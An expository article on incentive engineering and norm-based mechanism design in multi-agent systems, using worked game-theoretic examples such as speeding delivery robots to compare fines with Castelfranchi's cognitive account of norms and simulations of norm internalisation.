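# Incentive engineering and norm-based mechanism design in normative multi-agent systems

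## Norms, games and mechanism design: the concepts needed

A multi-agent system is a set of programs, robots or people that act in a shared environment, each pursuing its own goals. Incentive engineering and norm-based mechanism design regulate such a system from outside. They suit a designer (whoever sets the rules) who wants the system as a whole to behave in a certain way, such as avoiding collisions, but does not write the agents' programs or see inside them. In incentive engineering, the designer uses fines, taxes or rewards to change what agents gain or lose by their actions. In norm-based mechanism design, the designer sets explicit norms and sanctions for violating them. Both methods use game theory to predict how self-interested agents will respond.

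### The designer's problem

In the 1990s, a Stanford project called Gofer aimed to fill a planned building with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) uses the project to show the problems with two obvious methods of keeping robots out of each other's way. A single programmer could write everything, but nobody controls all the robots, and every arrival or departure could mean reprogramming the rest. Alternatively, people could program as they like and settle conflicts as they arise, through a central controller or negotiation between robots. Conflicts may then be so frequent that they overwhelm the controller or force the robots to negotiate at every step.

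They proposed a social law, a restriction on what robots may do that every programmer accepts in advance. For example, if all robots keep to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without a controller or negotiation.

The weak point is the assumption that all agents will obey. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged this assumption in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, and noted that obeying some laws might be irrational when different people design the agents. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) go further in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, saying that in open systems, where agents act for parties with competing interests, a designer has to account for agents that fail to comply or choose not to.

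### Agents, norms and normative systems

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses its own actions to pursue its own goals. A norm is a rule about what agents must do (an obligation), must not do (a prohibition) or may do (a permission). Agents can violate a norm unless the designer has made violation impossible, which is called regimentation. Under enforcement, the designer leaves violations possible, detects them and imposes a sanction. For example, a railway can regiment its ticket rule by putting a locked gate in front of the platform, or enforce it by letting everyone board and sending an inspector through the train.

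Gates can enforce only some norms. A gate can keep a passenger without a ticket off a platform, but, as Andrighetto and colleagues point out, no gate can make an autonomous agent perform an action it has decided against. A seller who wants a buyer to pay has to set a consequence for not paying, such as withholding the goods. Permissions raise a different difficulty. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) note that a designer can write obligations and prohibitions as constraints on behaviour, but that this does not seem to work for permissions, such as permission to use a protected file.

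A normative multi-agent system is a system of several agents in which explicitly represented norms regulate behaviour. Boella and colleagues add that the agents can decide whether to follow the norms, and that the system specifies how far the agents may change them. Their definition assumes nothing about how an agent works internally, so it suits a designer who has no access to the agents' internal workings. Explicit norms matter in practice because a specification that leaves out illegal behaviour contains no instructions for handling it when it occurs.

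### A game in which both players need a rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines game theory as the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes that none of them may have intended. A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies.

Suppose two rival firms each run a delivery robot in the same building, and each robot can obey the speed limit or break it. A speeding robot makes more deliveries and forces a slow one to keep stopping. If both robots speed, they obstruct each other. The table gives hourly profits in euros, with robot A's first.

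| | B keeps the limit | B speeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A speeds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps to the limit, A gets 5 by speeding and 3 by keeping to the limit. If B speeds, A gets 1 by speeding and 0 by keeping to the limit. Speeding is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning that it is A's best choice whatever B does. The game is symmetric, so speeding is also dominant for B. Both players speed and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept to the limit.

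The pair (speed, speed) is also a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The pair that both firms would prefer is not an equilibrium, because either robot could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by breaking the limit. Any game with this ordering of payoffs, here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0, is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the general form.

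Announcing a speed limit changes none of these numbers, so robots that care only about profit will ignore it. But if a speeding robot always pays a fine *f*, the 5 becomes 5 − *f* and the 1 becomes 1 − *f*. Keeping the limit is then the better reply to a slow robot if *f* exceeds 2 (so that 3 > 5 − *f*), and to a speeding robot if *f* exceeds 1. With a fine of 3, keeping the limit is dominant, so both firms earn 3 and neither pays the fine.

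With a fine of 1.50, a robot still earns more by speeding if the other robot is slow (3.50 rather than 3), but less if the other robot speeds (−0.50 rather than 0). Leaving aside randomised strategies, the game then has two equilibria, each with one robot speeding and the other keeping to the limit. The firm whose robot keeps to the limit earns nothing, which is less than it earned without a fine.

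### Mechanism design

In mechanism design, the designer starts with a desired outcome and looks for a game that will produce it, whereas the speeding example started with a game and asked how people would play it. *Normative Programs and Normative Mechanism Design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2011) gives the standard vocabulary. A preference profile lists one preference for each agent. A social choice function assigns to each profile the outcome the designer wants. A mechanism is a set of rules that fixes which actions are available to the agents and what follows from them. It implements the social choice function if agents who play rationally, given their preferences, reach the outcome the function assigns to their profile.

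The designer needs a function, not just a target outcome, because the right outcome often depends on preferences that only the agents know. In an auction, the seller may want the object to go to whoever values it most, without knowing who that is. Bidders have reason to bid less than the object is worth to them if the winner pays the winning bid, but not if the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the object is worth 10 to a bidder. If the best rival bid is 7, any bid above 7 wins at a price of 7, for a gain of 3, so bidding below 10 gains nothing and risks losing the object. If the best rival bid is 12, bidding 10 loses the auction and costs nothing, while bidding 13 wins at a loss of 2. Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, and when everyone follows it, the object goes to the bidder who values it most.

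Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson won the 2007 Nobel economics prize for their work on mechanism design. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release*, the theory has helped economists identify efficient trading mechanisms, regulation schemes and voting procedures.

"Rational play" hides a choice, however. According to *Implementation theory*, a designer who insists that every agent should have a dominant strategy gets mainly negative results, and Nash equilibrium allows considerably more. What it allows was the subject of Maskin (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, who showed that two conditions are together enough for implementation. Monotonicity requires that a chosen outcome stay chosen if it does not fall, in anyone's ranking, relative to any alternative. No veto power requires that an outcome be chosen if everyone, or everyone but one, ranks it first. (The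 result needs at least three agents.)

Games can also have several equilibria, so a designer has to decide whether one good equilibrium is enough or all of them must be good. Under Maskin's definition of implementation, every desired outcome must arise in some Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium must yield a desired outcome. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023) distinguishes weak implementation, where at least one equilibrium must reach the goal, from strong implementation, where an equilibrium must exist and every equilibrium must reach the goal.

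In the speeding robots example, if the fine is exactly 2, a robot facing a slow rival earns 3 whether it speeds or not. Both robots keeping to the limit is then an equilibrium, but so is either robot speeding alone, since the speeding robot gains nothing by slowing down. The fine therefore implements the speed limit only weakly, while a slightly larger fine would implement it strongly.

### Systems that keep running

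A payoff table describes a single encounter, but robots in a building meet repeatedly, and what they do now affects what they can do next. The usual model for this is the concurrent game structure, which Bulling and Dastani took from work by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman. It is a graph of states in which every agent has certain actions available in each state, all agents choose at once, and their combined choices determine the next state.

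For example, two robots share a corridor that is either "clear" or "blocked". In the clear state, each robot goes slow or fast. If both go fast, they collide and the next state is blocked; otherwise the corridor stays clear. In the blocked state, the robots can only wait while staff remove the obstruction, and the next state is clear. A strategy, in its simplest form, fixes one action for each state. Once every agent has a strategy, the system follows a single infinite run. Starting from the clear state, the run alternates between clear and blocked forever if both robots go fast whenever they can, and stays clear if both always go slow.

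Designers need a language for stating which runs they want. Most work on norm-based mechanism design uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not".

| Operator | True at a point in a run if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always | the condition holds now and at every later state | always not blocked: the robots never collide |
| eventually | the condition holds now or at some later state | eventually blocked: a collision comes sooner or later |
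| next | the condition holds in the following state | next clear: the corridor is clear after the coming move |
| until | one condition holds up to the moment when another does, and that moment comes | clear until blocked: the corridor stays clear up to a collision, which does occur |

The operators can be combined. "Always eventually clear" means that the corridor reopens every time it jams, which is true even of the two fast robots. The stronger property, "always not blocked", is true of the slow pair but not the fast pair. A designer who wants the stronger property can now ask precisely whether all the runs that result from equilibrium strategies satisfy the formula, which is the question of mechanism design. Answering it also requires knowing which runs each agent prefers, and LTL formulas can describe those preferences too.

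### Norms as mechanisms and norms as equilibria

So far a norm has been something a designer imposes on a game. Hurwicz and other economists understand institutions this way. On this view, a norm is part of the rules of a game, or changes the rules of an existing one, and its purpose is to make good outcomes the equilibria. The fine for speeding and a ban that removes the fast action are both norms in this sense.

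Another tradition, going back to Thomas Schelling, David Lewis and Edna Ullmann-Margalit, treats a norm as an equilibrium that emerges from the players' own behaviour. The standard example is driving on one side of the road. Suppose two drivers who meet get 1 each if they have chosen the same side and 0 otherwise. If a share *p* of the population drives on the left, a driver gets *p* on average by driving on the left and 1 − *p* by driving on the right. Once *p* passes one half, left is the better choice, so more drivers switch to it and the custom sustains itself without police.

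A norm imposed on a game works only if somebody enforces it, and the enforcer is also an agent, who may find it more profitable to ignore violations. An emergent equilibrium needs no enforcer, but many equilibria are not norms in any ordinary sense. In the table above, mutual speeding is an equilibrium that nobody would call a norm, and the rule that would help both firms is not an equilibrium.

Repeating the game narrows the difference. Suppose that after every hour the two robots meet again with probability *d*, and that each keeps the limit until the other speeds, then speeds from then on. Keeping the limit has an expected payoff of 3/(1 − *d*). Breaking it yields 5 at once and 1 in each later hour, for an expected payoff of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the limit is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more, so the robots can then sustain the speed limit without a fine. But permanent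 speeding is also an equilibrium, and the payoffs don't determine which of the two the robots will settle into. Some theorists therefore treat norms as devices for selecting among equilibria.

The two views are compatible, since customs can develop within designed rules, but they give a designer different tasks. One involves writing and enforcing rules, and the other involves finding a pattern of behaviour that agents will keep up by themselves.

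### A short history

Computer scientists came to the subject through social laws, which Shoham and Tennenholtz presented in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992), three years before their longer article. Conte and Castelfranchi published *Cognitive and Social Action* in 1995, and their group in Rome developed a cognitive theory in which norms work through agents' beliefs and goals as well as through outside pressure. Castelfranchi's *A Cognitive Framing for Norm Change* (2015) describes norms as "within minds and out of minds". A symposium series on normative multi-agent systems began in 2005. *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008) reports that the organisers of the second meeting, in 2007, saw researchers moving from a legal view of norms to an interactionist one. Bulling and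 Dastani proposed normative mechanism design in a two-page abstract in 2011 and worked it out the same year in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*. Their *Norm-based mechanism design* (2016) gives the full treatment. More recent work, including *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games* (2023), keeps the game structures and the temporal logic but has the designer adjust the agents' payoffs directly.

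## Castelfranchi's account of norms and his case against reducing them to incentives

In the speeding example, a fine worked only by changing numbers in a payoff table. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, objects that this picture leaves out much of what norms do. Fines make existing options worse, and bans remove them, but a norm can also give people a goal they never had, such as filing a tax return. He calls such goals duties and distinguishes them from desires because they come from outside, from a group or an authority. He argues that explaining how a norm changes behaviour requires a model of how it enters an agent's beliefs and goals.

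### From reading a rule to acting on it

Suppose a sign in a hospital ward tells visitors to switch off their phones. In the model that Castelfranchi developed with Conte and Frank Dignum, a norm that works as intended takes a visitor through these steps:

1. She recognises the sign as a norm, issued by someone with authority over the ward, and not as a private request or a joke.
2. She believes that it applies to her. A nurse who reads the same sign stops here, because it addresses visitors.
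3. She accepts the norm and forms a normative goal, to have her phone off.
4. She weighs this goal against her others (she may be expecting a call from her daughter) and decides to comply or to violate.
5. She acts on the decision. She may still press the wrong button, and so violate the norm without intending to.
6. She notices whether other visitors comply, and may tell them about the rule or reproach them.

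The visitor may drop the goal along the way because it conflicts with another goal or with another norm she accepts, or because she finds that she cannot carry it out. When she decides whether to comply, she weighs the probability and severity of punishment alongside the value she puts on respecting norms, the feelings she expects after a violation and the harm a violation would do. In Castelfranchi's model, incentives affect compliance, but as one consideration within this one step, whereas a payoff table starts at the decision and assumes the earlier steps.

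People do not go through all these steps every time they follow a norm. Drivers stop at a red light by habit, without thinking of the prohibition. But if an ambulance comes up behind with its siren on, a driver may recall that crossing is forbidden and decide to cross anyway. Castelfranchi regards the habit as a shortcut that skips the belief and the goal, which remain available when something unusual happens.

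He and his colleagues also designed software agents along these lines. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), their architecture lets agents recognise norms, adopt them or deliberately violate them when appropriate.

### Adopting someone else's goal

Castelfranchi uses goal-adoption to explain the step from belief to normative goal, in which another person's goal comes to steer an agent that pursues its own. An agent *x* adopts the goal *p* from *y* if *x* believes that *y* has the goal *p*, and has the goal *p* itself because of that belief. In his formula, *x*'s goal is relative to the belief, so it lasts only as long as *x* thinks *y* wants *p*. If you plan to drive a friend to the station and the friend decides to stay, you drop the plan.

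He concedes that the definition is too loose, since it may also cover imitation. Someone who wants a red bicycle because a neighbour wants one fits the definition but does nothing for the neighbour. In a tighter version, *x*'s goal is that *y* obtain *p*, which requires that *p* come true and that *y* know it.

Castelfranchi distinguishes three kinds of goal adoption, not all of them benevolent. In terminal adoption, which he thinks is rare, *x* acts for *y*'s sake without seeking any further advantage. In instrumental adoption, *x* helps *y* for a private return, as Adam Smith's baker wants customers to have bread because he wants their money. In cooperative adoption, two agents depend on each other for the same goal, like two people carrying a piano they both own. The baker can gain by cheating his customers on weight, whereas a carrier who lets go damages his own property.

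Goal-adhesion is a stronger form of adoption in which *y* also wants *x* to adopt the goal, and *x* does so partly because *x* knows this. Simply helping someone doesn't require this, since the person may not have asked for help or may not want it. In adhesion, *x* is responding to a request, even if only an implicit one. Obedience is a kind of adhesion, and obeying a norm is a kind of obedience in which the request is addressed to a whole class of people, which is why the hospital visitor had to work out whether she belonged to the class.

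### The seat on the bus

In Castelfranchi's example, a pregnant woman standing on a bus wants a seated man to give her his place. No official rule entitles her to it, but she believes she has a right to the seat and wants him to acknowledge that right. Castelfranchi, who had analysed claimed rights of this kind in 2003, goes through the reasons the man might have for getting up, each of which would get her the seat.

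| Why the man gets up | Does he adopt her goal? | Does he acknowledge her right? |
|---|---|---|
| The bus has reached his stop | No | No |
| He pities her, or is attracted to her | Yes | No |
| He is afraid of her | Yes | No |
| She offers him two dollars | Yes | No |
| He believes that the seat is hers by right | Yes | Yes |

His reason for giving up the seat affects what she owes him. If he acts from pity, he treats her as weak and she owes him gratitude, but if he acknowledges that she has a right to the seat, she owes him nothing, and he would have been in her debt had he refused. Castelfranchi adds that the reason also affects how likely and how ready people are to give up the seat. The two-dollar payment is the simplest example. A woman who has to buy a seat twice a day spends four dollars a day on something that other passengers would otherwise give her for nothing.

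The example is most convincing when the people involved can lose social standing. It is weaker for two delivery robots that meet in a corridor, because it makes no difference to either robot whether the other gives way out of respect, and their owners care about the deliveries.

### Ideal and sub-ideal compliance

Castelfranchi extends the point from rights to norms. Compliance is ideal if the agent complies because it recognizes the norm and the authority behind it. It is sub-ideal if the agent complies to avoid a sanction, which for Castelfranchi includes guilt and self-reproach as well as fines. For example, a general who gives an order expects soldiers to carry it out because the right person gave it. If they carry it out from friendship, fear or hope of a bonus, they have done what he ordered but have not, strictly, obeyed him.

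He had drawn a similar contrast in 1999 between orders, pleas and requests for favours. A speaker can use any of the three to seek the same act, but each time wants the hearer to act from a different motive. Two people may therefore agree on what to do and still disagree about the motive for doing it.

Ideal compliance in this sense doesn't require understanding what the norm is for. A mother makes her son brush his teeth every evening to prevent decay, and the boy brushes them to obey her, with no idea what decay is. Castelfranchi thinks citizens often obey governments in the same way. But a driver who keeps to the speed limit only because he finds that speed comfortable isn't obeying the rule, since he would have driven at that speed without it.

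### Four premises and a conclusion

The case against reducing norms to incentives rests on four premises:

1. A norm prescribes a motive as well as an act.
2. Sanctions apply only once the norm has failed.
3. The main function of a sanction is to signal disapproval, and the cost it imposes is secondary.
4. A norm presupposes that agents are able to violate it.

Castelfranchi concludes that a norm is neither a price on an action nor a hard constraint that makes the action impossible. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless car that always exceeds the speed limit because its owner wants to show that the rich can afford to ignore the law. If the fine were a price, the owner would have bought a faster journey and done nothing wrong. Most people would say instead that the owner broke the rule and then paid the fine, so the ordinary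 concept of a norm includes an idea of wrongdoing that the concept of a price lacks.

**Motives.** The claim that norms prescribe a motive fits the general and the bus passenger well. It fits a fire lane less well, because a city that just wants the lane clear is satisfied if drivers stay out for fear of being towed. Castelfranchi can answer that these drivers comply, though sub-ideally. But then the claim is only about what the issuer of a norm would ideally like, and some issuers want only the behaviour. Shoham and Tennenholtz, for example, needed their robots to keep to the right but did not need them to respect the rule.

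Some agents may also lack the required motives. Castelfranchi distinguishes agents who respond only to legal and economic sanctions from those who also care about approval or reputation, and from those who also respond to inner rewards and values. He says that norms address agents with inner values and help to create such agents. The profit-seeking delivery robots respond only to economic sanctions. If the right motive is part of what makes a rule a norm, their speed limit is not a norm, and this definition would exclude many of the systems this field studies. If the motive is only an ideal, the robots can follow norms, but the fine fully explains their compliance.

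Machines are not necessarily limited to sub-ideal compliance. Adoption and adhesion, as Castelfranchi defines them, require beliefs and goals, and a programmer can give both to a software agent, as his own architecture does. Guilt and respect are harder to build and may be impossible. But only whoever programs the agent can build in any of these, and in an open system that is usually not the designer of the norms.

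Sanctions follow violations, but threats come before them. With a fine of 3, both delivery robots kept to the limit, so the fine affected their behaviour without ever being imposed. Castelfranchi's own decision step includes the probability of punishment, so he can hardly say that sanctions matter only after a violation. He can still say that an agent who complies because of a threat complies for the wrong reason, but that is again an argument about motives.

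A more recent theory reverses Castelfranchi's order. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite, so sanctioning makes a norm exist. The theory concerns agents who act by completing patterns they have met before, and it includes a conjecture that newcomers adopt a group's norms by observing its sanctions. Someone who enters the hospital ward after the sign has fallen down could learn the phone rule without breaking it, by watching a nurse scold a visitor who did.

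The scolding nurse could support Castelfranchi's own view, because he thinks that punishment is mainly communication. People who punish let the violator know that they saw the act, that they condemn it and that the violator's reputation is in danger. He says that authorities seldom punish even legal violations, and that their main job is to proclaim norms and get people to recognise them. He admits it is paradoxical that people use sanctions to teach one another to obey for reasons other than sanctions.

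A public reprimand with a fine of one euro might deter somebody who cares about reputation as well as a fine of a hundred would, but it would not deter a delivery robot that gains 2 euros by speeding, so communication is not all that counts. When Castelfranchi asks why norms are backed by threats more often than by promises (he counts eight prohibitions among the Ten Commandments), he mentions that a violator ought to suffer a loss for the violation, and that people give losses more weight than equal gains. Both explanations depend on the penalty being a real loss. How much of a sanction's effect comes from the message seems to vary with the people or machines who receive it, so calling communication the "main function" of sanctions is too strong as a general claim.

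Of Castelfranchi's premises, the one with the most support from other researchers is that agents must be able to violate norms. He connects it with responsibility, since people blame someone only if they think the person could have acted otherwise and could have understood the consequences. Slavkovik and colleagues give a practical reason, which is that nobody can write constraints that cover every situation exactly, except in small, controlled environments. A driverless taxi that cannot exceed 50 km/h is no help to a passenger in a medical emergency, and a robot guide dog that cannot disobey will lead its owner in front of a car running a red light. They add that designers are tempted to replace norms with constraints in digital environments, where constraints are easier to impose than in physical ones, and that doing so can violate people's basic rights and make society less safe.

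These are good reasons for leaving many rules breakable, but they don't show that an unbreakable rule is not a norm. This field generally counts regimentation as a way of implementing norms. The premise that norms must be breakable also doesn't distinguish them from prices, since a price leaves every option open too. That distinction depends almost entirely on the claim about motives, which is true of some norms and doubtful for others.

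### The game-theoretic alternative

Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre developed a rival account in the 2000s. They treat the normative system, the body that issues and applies the norms, as if it were an agent with beliefs, desires and goals. Roughly, an agent has an obligation if the system wants the agent to do something, would count failure to do it as a violation, and would then impose a sanction the agent dislikes. The agent plays a game against the system and predicts how the system will respond before acting.

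Boella and van der Torre rank desires by priority, but their reasoning is easier to follow with money. Suppose a delivery robot gains 2 euros by speeding past a slow rival, and the fine is 3. The building office keeps the fine but must spend 4 to prove a violation. It would lose 1 on every case, so an office that cares only about money will not pursue any. A robot that foresees this will speed, although the fine exceeds its gain. If the fine rises to 4.50, the office makes 0.50 on each case and has a reason to act, and the robot would lose 2.50 by speeding. The earlier payoff table does not show this problem because its fixed fine is always collected.

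This account attributes goals to agents and to the system, so it is not behaviourist, and it has room for an agent who simply wants there to be no violations. It can even put a number on duty. If obeying the limit is worth 2.50 euros to a robot, the robot will forgo the 2 euros without any fine, just as it would if it faced a fine of 2.50 that was certain to be imposed. This is enough for someone who only wants to predict what this robot will do in this corridor.

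The number does not explain why a notice from the building office would create the duty when the same notice from a rival firm would not, or why an agent who acquires the duty starts to watch others. Castelfranchi explains the first by the recognition of authority and the second by the adoption of a goal that covers a whole class of agents. His argument therefore succeeds against the idea that incentives explain how norms work, but it is much weaker against using payoffs to predict a choice once the agents' motives are known. Experiments could test whether the two kinds of motive also produce different behaviour, and Conte and Castelfranchi made predictions about this in 2001.

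Van der Torre's later work moves partly away from simple payoffs. In a paper he co-wrote, Slavkovik and colleagues model a user of a social media platform that bans images of female nipples, including those in videos about breast self-examination. The user can obey, or post such a video openly in protest and accept a ban. Each reason has one weight for the option it supports and a separate weight against the alternative. Public health, pressure for reform and openness support posting with weights of 3, 3 and 2, a total of 8. The reasons for obeying count against posting with a total weight of 3, so posting is acceptable.

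The model also determines whether posting is required. The same reasons for protest weigh against obeying, with a total weight of 5. Avoiding the ban and preserving general compliance each have a weight of 2 in favour of obeying, for a total of 4. Since 5 exceeds 4, the user should post. If avoiding the ban had a weight of 3, the totals would be equal, and posting would be acceptable but not required. The sanction matters in this calculation, as it does in Castelfranchi's decision step, but only as one reason among several. The weights are illustrative, and the model does not specify where an agent gets them.

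### What the designer can see

A designer may accept everything Castelfranchi says about minds and still not need it. Two robots that stay within the limit produce the same log, even if one respects the rule and the other fears the fine. The designer can calculate how a fine of 3 affects any agent that maximises profit, but can't guarantee that a stranger's robot will respect any rule. Slavkovik and colleagues take this position. They assume that nobody knows the agents' internal architecture, and they judge that a language for specifying each agent's beliefs and goals is unnecessary for their purpose and might be prohibitive. They cite Castelfranchi's analysis of expectations, which is based on beliefs and goals, but don't use it because it is perhaps more detailed than they need.

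Their own system nevertheless has to take agents' reasons into account. Suppose two taxis drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, one to save time and the other to get a sick passenger to hospital. Although the behaviour is the same, the system sanctions the first and can waive the sanction for the second. It relies on the justification the agent offers, and checks that this is relevant, consistent with the recorded account and not contradicted by reliable evidence. It treats a violation that fits none of the special categories as ordinary disobedience.

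This is a workable compromise between the two positions. The institution does not look inside the taxi, but it accepts that the same act can deserve different responses depending on the reason for it. However, the compromise also gives agents an incentive to lie. A taxi company could program its cars to report an emergency on every fast trip, and the institution would need independent evidence, such as hospital admission records, to catch the false reports.

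### Control by the agents themselves

Fines need an enforcer, and Castelfranchi's theory suggests why some people might volunteer. The hospital visitor who accepts the phone rule accepts it for visitors in general. She predicts that the others will comply and wants them to, so a ringing phone both surprises and disappoints her. She has also missed her daughter's call to follow the rule, and wants the others to do their share. If she reproaches the offender, she expects the rest of the ward to approve. Visitors who keep their phones silent help too, because they show newcomers that the rule is in force.

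He had made the engineering case for such control in 2000. He argued that computer scientists were trying to secure social order with rigid formal rules, infrastructures that constrain what agents can do, and security devices. He thought designers should use these and every other available approach, but expected decentralised control by autonomous agents to be among the most effective.

Work-to-rule protests show why rigid rules are not enough. Railway staff who follow every written instruction can nearly stop the trains, because normal service depends on their judgement about which instructions to bend and when. A colleague who understands why a guard skipped a check can overlook it, but an automatic lock enforces the check whatever the reason for skipping it.

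Decentralised control can help even with agents who care only about money. If inspectors catch 5% of speeding robots, a fine has to exceed 40 euros to outweigh a gain of 2 euros from speeding. If reports from other robots raise the share caught to 50%, a fine just above 4 euros is enough. However, the lower fine works only if robots are willing to report, and a robot that cares only about its own profit will not spend time reporting unless somebody pays it. Castelfranchi's volunteers therefore have to be agents who have adopted the norm.

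Such agents will uphold any norm they have adopted, good or bad. Castelfranchi acknowledges that people who obey a norm without understanding its purpose cannot tell whether it serves the common good or only the interests of those who made it. Norms that a population enforces on itself may also be hard to remove. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* conjectures that populations tend to keep established norms because each act of sanctioning strengthens the precedent for the next, and holds that only collective action can change them. If a building office leaves enforcement of the speed limit to the robots and their owners, they may therefore keep enforcing it after the office has widened the corridor and withdrawn the rule.

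## Compliance from incentives and compliance from internalised norms

In 2001, Conte and Castelfranchi used the argument about motives to predict behaviour. They defined an incentive as extra utility that an outside body gives an individual agent for an action that benefits the system. They then compared incentive-driven agents with normative agents. An incentive-driven agent treats a norm as information about sanctions, and complies when doing so gives it more utility than violating the norm. A normative agent complies because the norm prescribes the action, which is roughly what Castelfranchi calls ideal compliance.

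If a large enough sanction follows every violation, incentive-driven and normative agents both comply. Conte and Castelfranchi expected, but did not show, that the two would differ once punishment became uncertain. Violations would spread quickly among incentive-driven agents, and compliance might collapse. Compliance among normative agents would fluctuate or, at worst, decline gradually.

The collapse is plausible in the delivery robot example. A robot that gains 2 euros by speeding and faces a fine of 3 euros obeys the limit only if it expects the chance of a fine to be above two in three. If the building's inspectors can handle seven cases a day and ten robots speed, the chance of a fine is 70% and speeding doesn't pay. If an eleventh robot speeds, the chance drops to 64%, speeding pays for every robot, and each further violator lowers the chance again. A robot that has internalised the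 limit obeys it whatever the chance of a fine.

### Agents that stop calculating

Nine years later, Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, built agents that can move from complying because of incentives to complying because they have internalised a norm. Each agent keeps a running estimate, between 0 and 1, of the norm's salience, meaning how important and active the norm is in its group. This estimate rises and falls with what the agent does and sees.

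| Event | Weight in the agent's estimate of salience |
|---|---|
| The agent itself cooperates | +0.99 |
| The agent itself defects | −0.99 |
| A neighbour cooperates | +0.33 |
| A neighbour defects and nobody punishes it | −0.66 |
| Someone punishes a defector without comment | +0.33 |
| Someone punishes a defector and cites the norm | +0.99 |
| Someone states the norm | +0.99 |

The last three count only if they come from an agent that cooperates itself.

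The simulation compares three types of agent. Strategic agents know nothing of norms and repeat whichever action has paid best. Calculating agents know the norm, estimate the chance of punishment, and defect when they put it at 30% or less. Internalisers start out as calculating agents. Once salience passes a threshold and the calculation has come out the same way often enough, they stop calculating and comply automatically, but they keep tracking salience and go back to calculating if it drops. (The paper calls the second type "normative", but fear of punishment is their only reason to comply, so the internalisers are the nearer match to Conte and Castelfranchi's normative agents.)

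In each run, 100 agents met in random pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma. Ten were educators, who held a norm of cooperation from the start and sent messages about it. The other 90 were internalisers and strategic agents in varying proportions. After each game, a player could punish a defecting opponent, which reduced the punisher's payoff by 1 and the defector's by 4. The experimenters controlled how often punishment was possible. The rate stayed constant, rose, fell, or switched suddenly from always to never or the reverse.

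Andrighetto and colleagues plot the cooperation rates without tabulating them, but their ranking is clear. As punishment faded, strategic agents began to defect, and cooperation lasted longer in populations with more internalisers. When punishment stopped abruptly at step 600, about the time internalisers needed to adopt the norm as their own, large groups of internalisers kept cooperating, while small groups gave up sooner. Strategic agents defected as soon as the perceived risk fell below their threshold. Populations with more internalisers also needed fewer punishments, so enforcement took fewer resources.

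Much of this follows from the design. An agent that has stopped calculating cannot respond to a lower risk of punishment until its salience falls, so it is bound to keep complying for longer than one that recalculates every round. The weights explain why the result also depends on how many agents of each type there are. With no punishment and no messages, a neighbour's cooperation adds half as much to salience as a neighbour's defection takes away, so other agents' behaviour sustains the norm only while cooperators outnumber defectors by more than two to one. A population of seventy internalisers, ten educators and twenty strategic agents is well above that ratio, while one with twenty internalisers, ten educators and seventy strategic agents is far below it.

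The collapse in compliance among the calculating agents is also partly an artefact of giving them all the same 30% threshold. If their thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 60%, a fall in the perceived risk from 40% to 30% would make only one in six of them start defecting. Compliance would then decline gradually even in a population that cared only about punishment. A gradual decline is therefore not, by itself, a sign of normative motives, because it can also come from differences between agents.

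Although the study favours internalisers, it concludes that a population made up entirely of them would not perform best, contrary to the initial supposition that it might. Internalisers return to calculation only when they see violations, so they need some strategic or calculating agents around them to show that a norm has lost its force.

### Punishment with and without a message

An important assumption in the table of weights is that punishment that cites the norm raises salience three times as much as punishment that does not. *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance* (Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2011) examines the consequences of this assumption. The paper reserves the word "sanction" for punishment with a message, but this report continues to use it for both kinds.

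Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the delivery robots. An agent cooperates with a probability that depends on two drives. Each round, the self-interested drive shifts by the change in the agent's reward divided by the range of possible rewards, and the direction depends on whether the agent cooperated or defected. If it defects and a fine of 3 cuts its reward from 5 to 2, the drive shifts towards cooperation by 3 divided by that range. The normative drive rises with the norm's salience, but only after the agent has recognised the norm, which takes at least two explicit messages and ten observed acts of compliance or enforcement.

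A fine of 5 leaves a defector with nothing when its opponent cooperates, while a fine of 3 leaves it with 2, only slightly less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. When ten agents held the norm at the start, the larger fine reduced defection much more. The smaller fine established cooperation only when a message came with it.

The researchers also let agents adjust the fine. Agents raised it by 0.1 when defections were too common and not falling, and otherwise lowered it by 0.1. The table gives averages per time step.

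| Regime | Acts of punishment | Damage per act | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine, no message | 4.87 | 5.00 | 24.37 |
| Adjusted fine, no message | 2.11 | 5.16 | 10.92 |
| Fixed fine with message | 1.59 | 5.00 | 7.93 |
| Adjusted fine with message | 1.16 | 3.70 | 4.30 |

Adding a message to the fixed fine cut the total damage by about two thirds, more than adjusting the fine did. Without messages, adjusting the fine also produced a cycle in which the fine fell while agents cooperated, until defecting became profitable again. Defections then rose, and the fine rose after them. Conte and Castelfranchi had expected fluctuations from normative agents, but here self-interested agents produced them.

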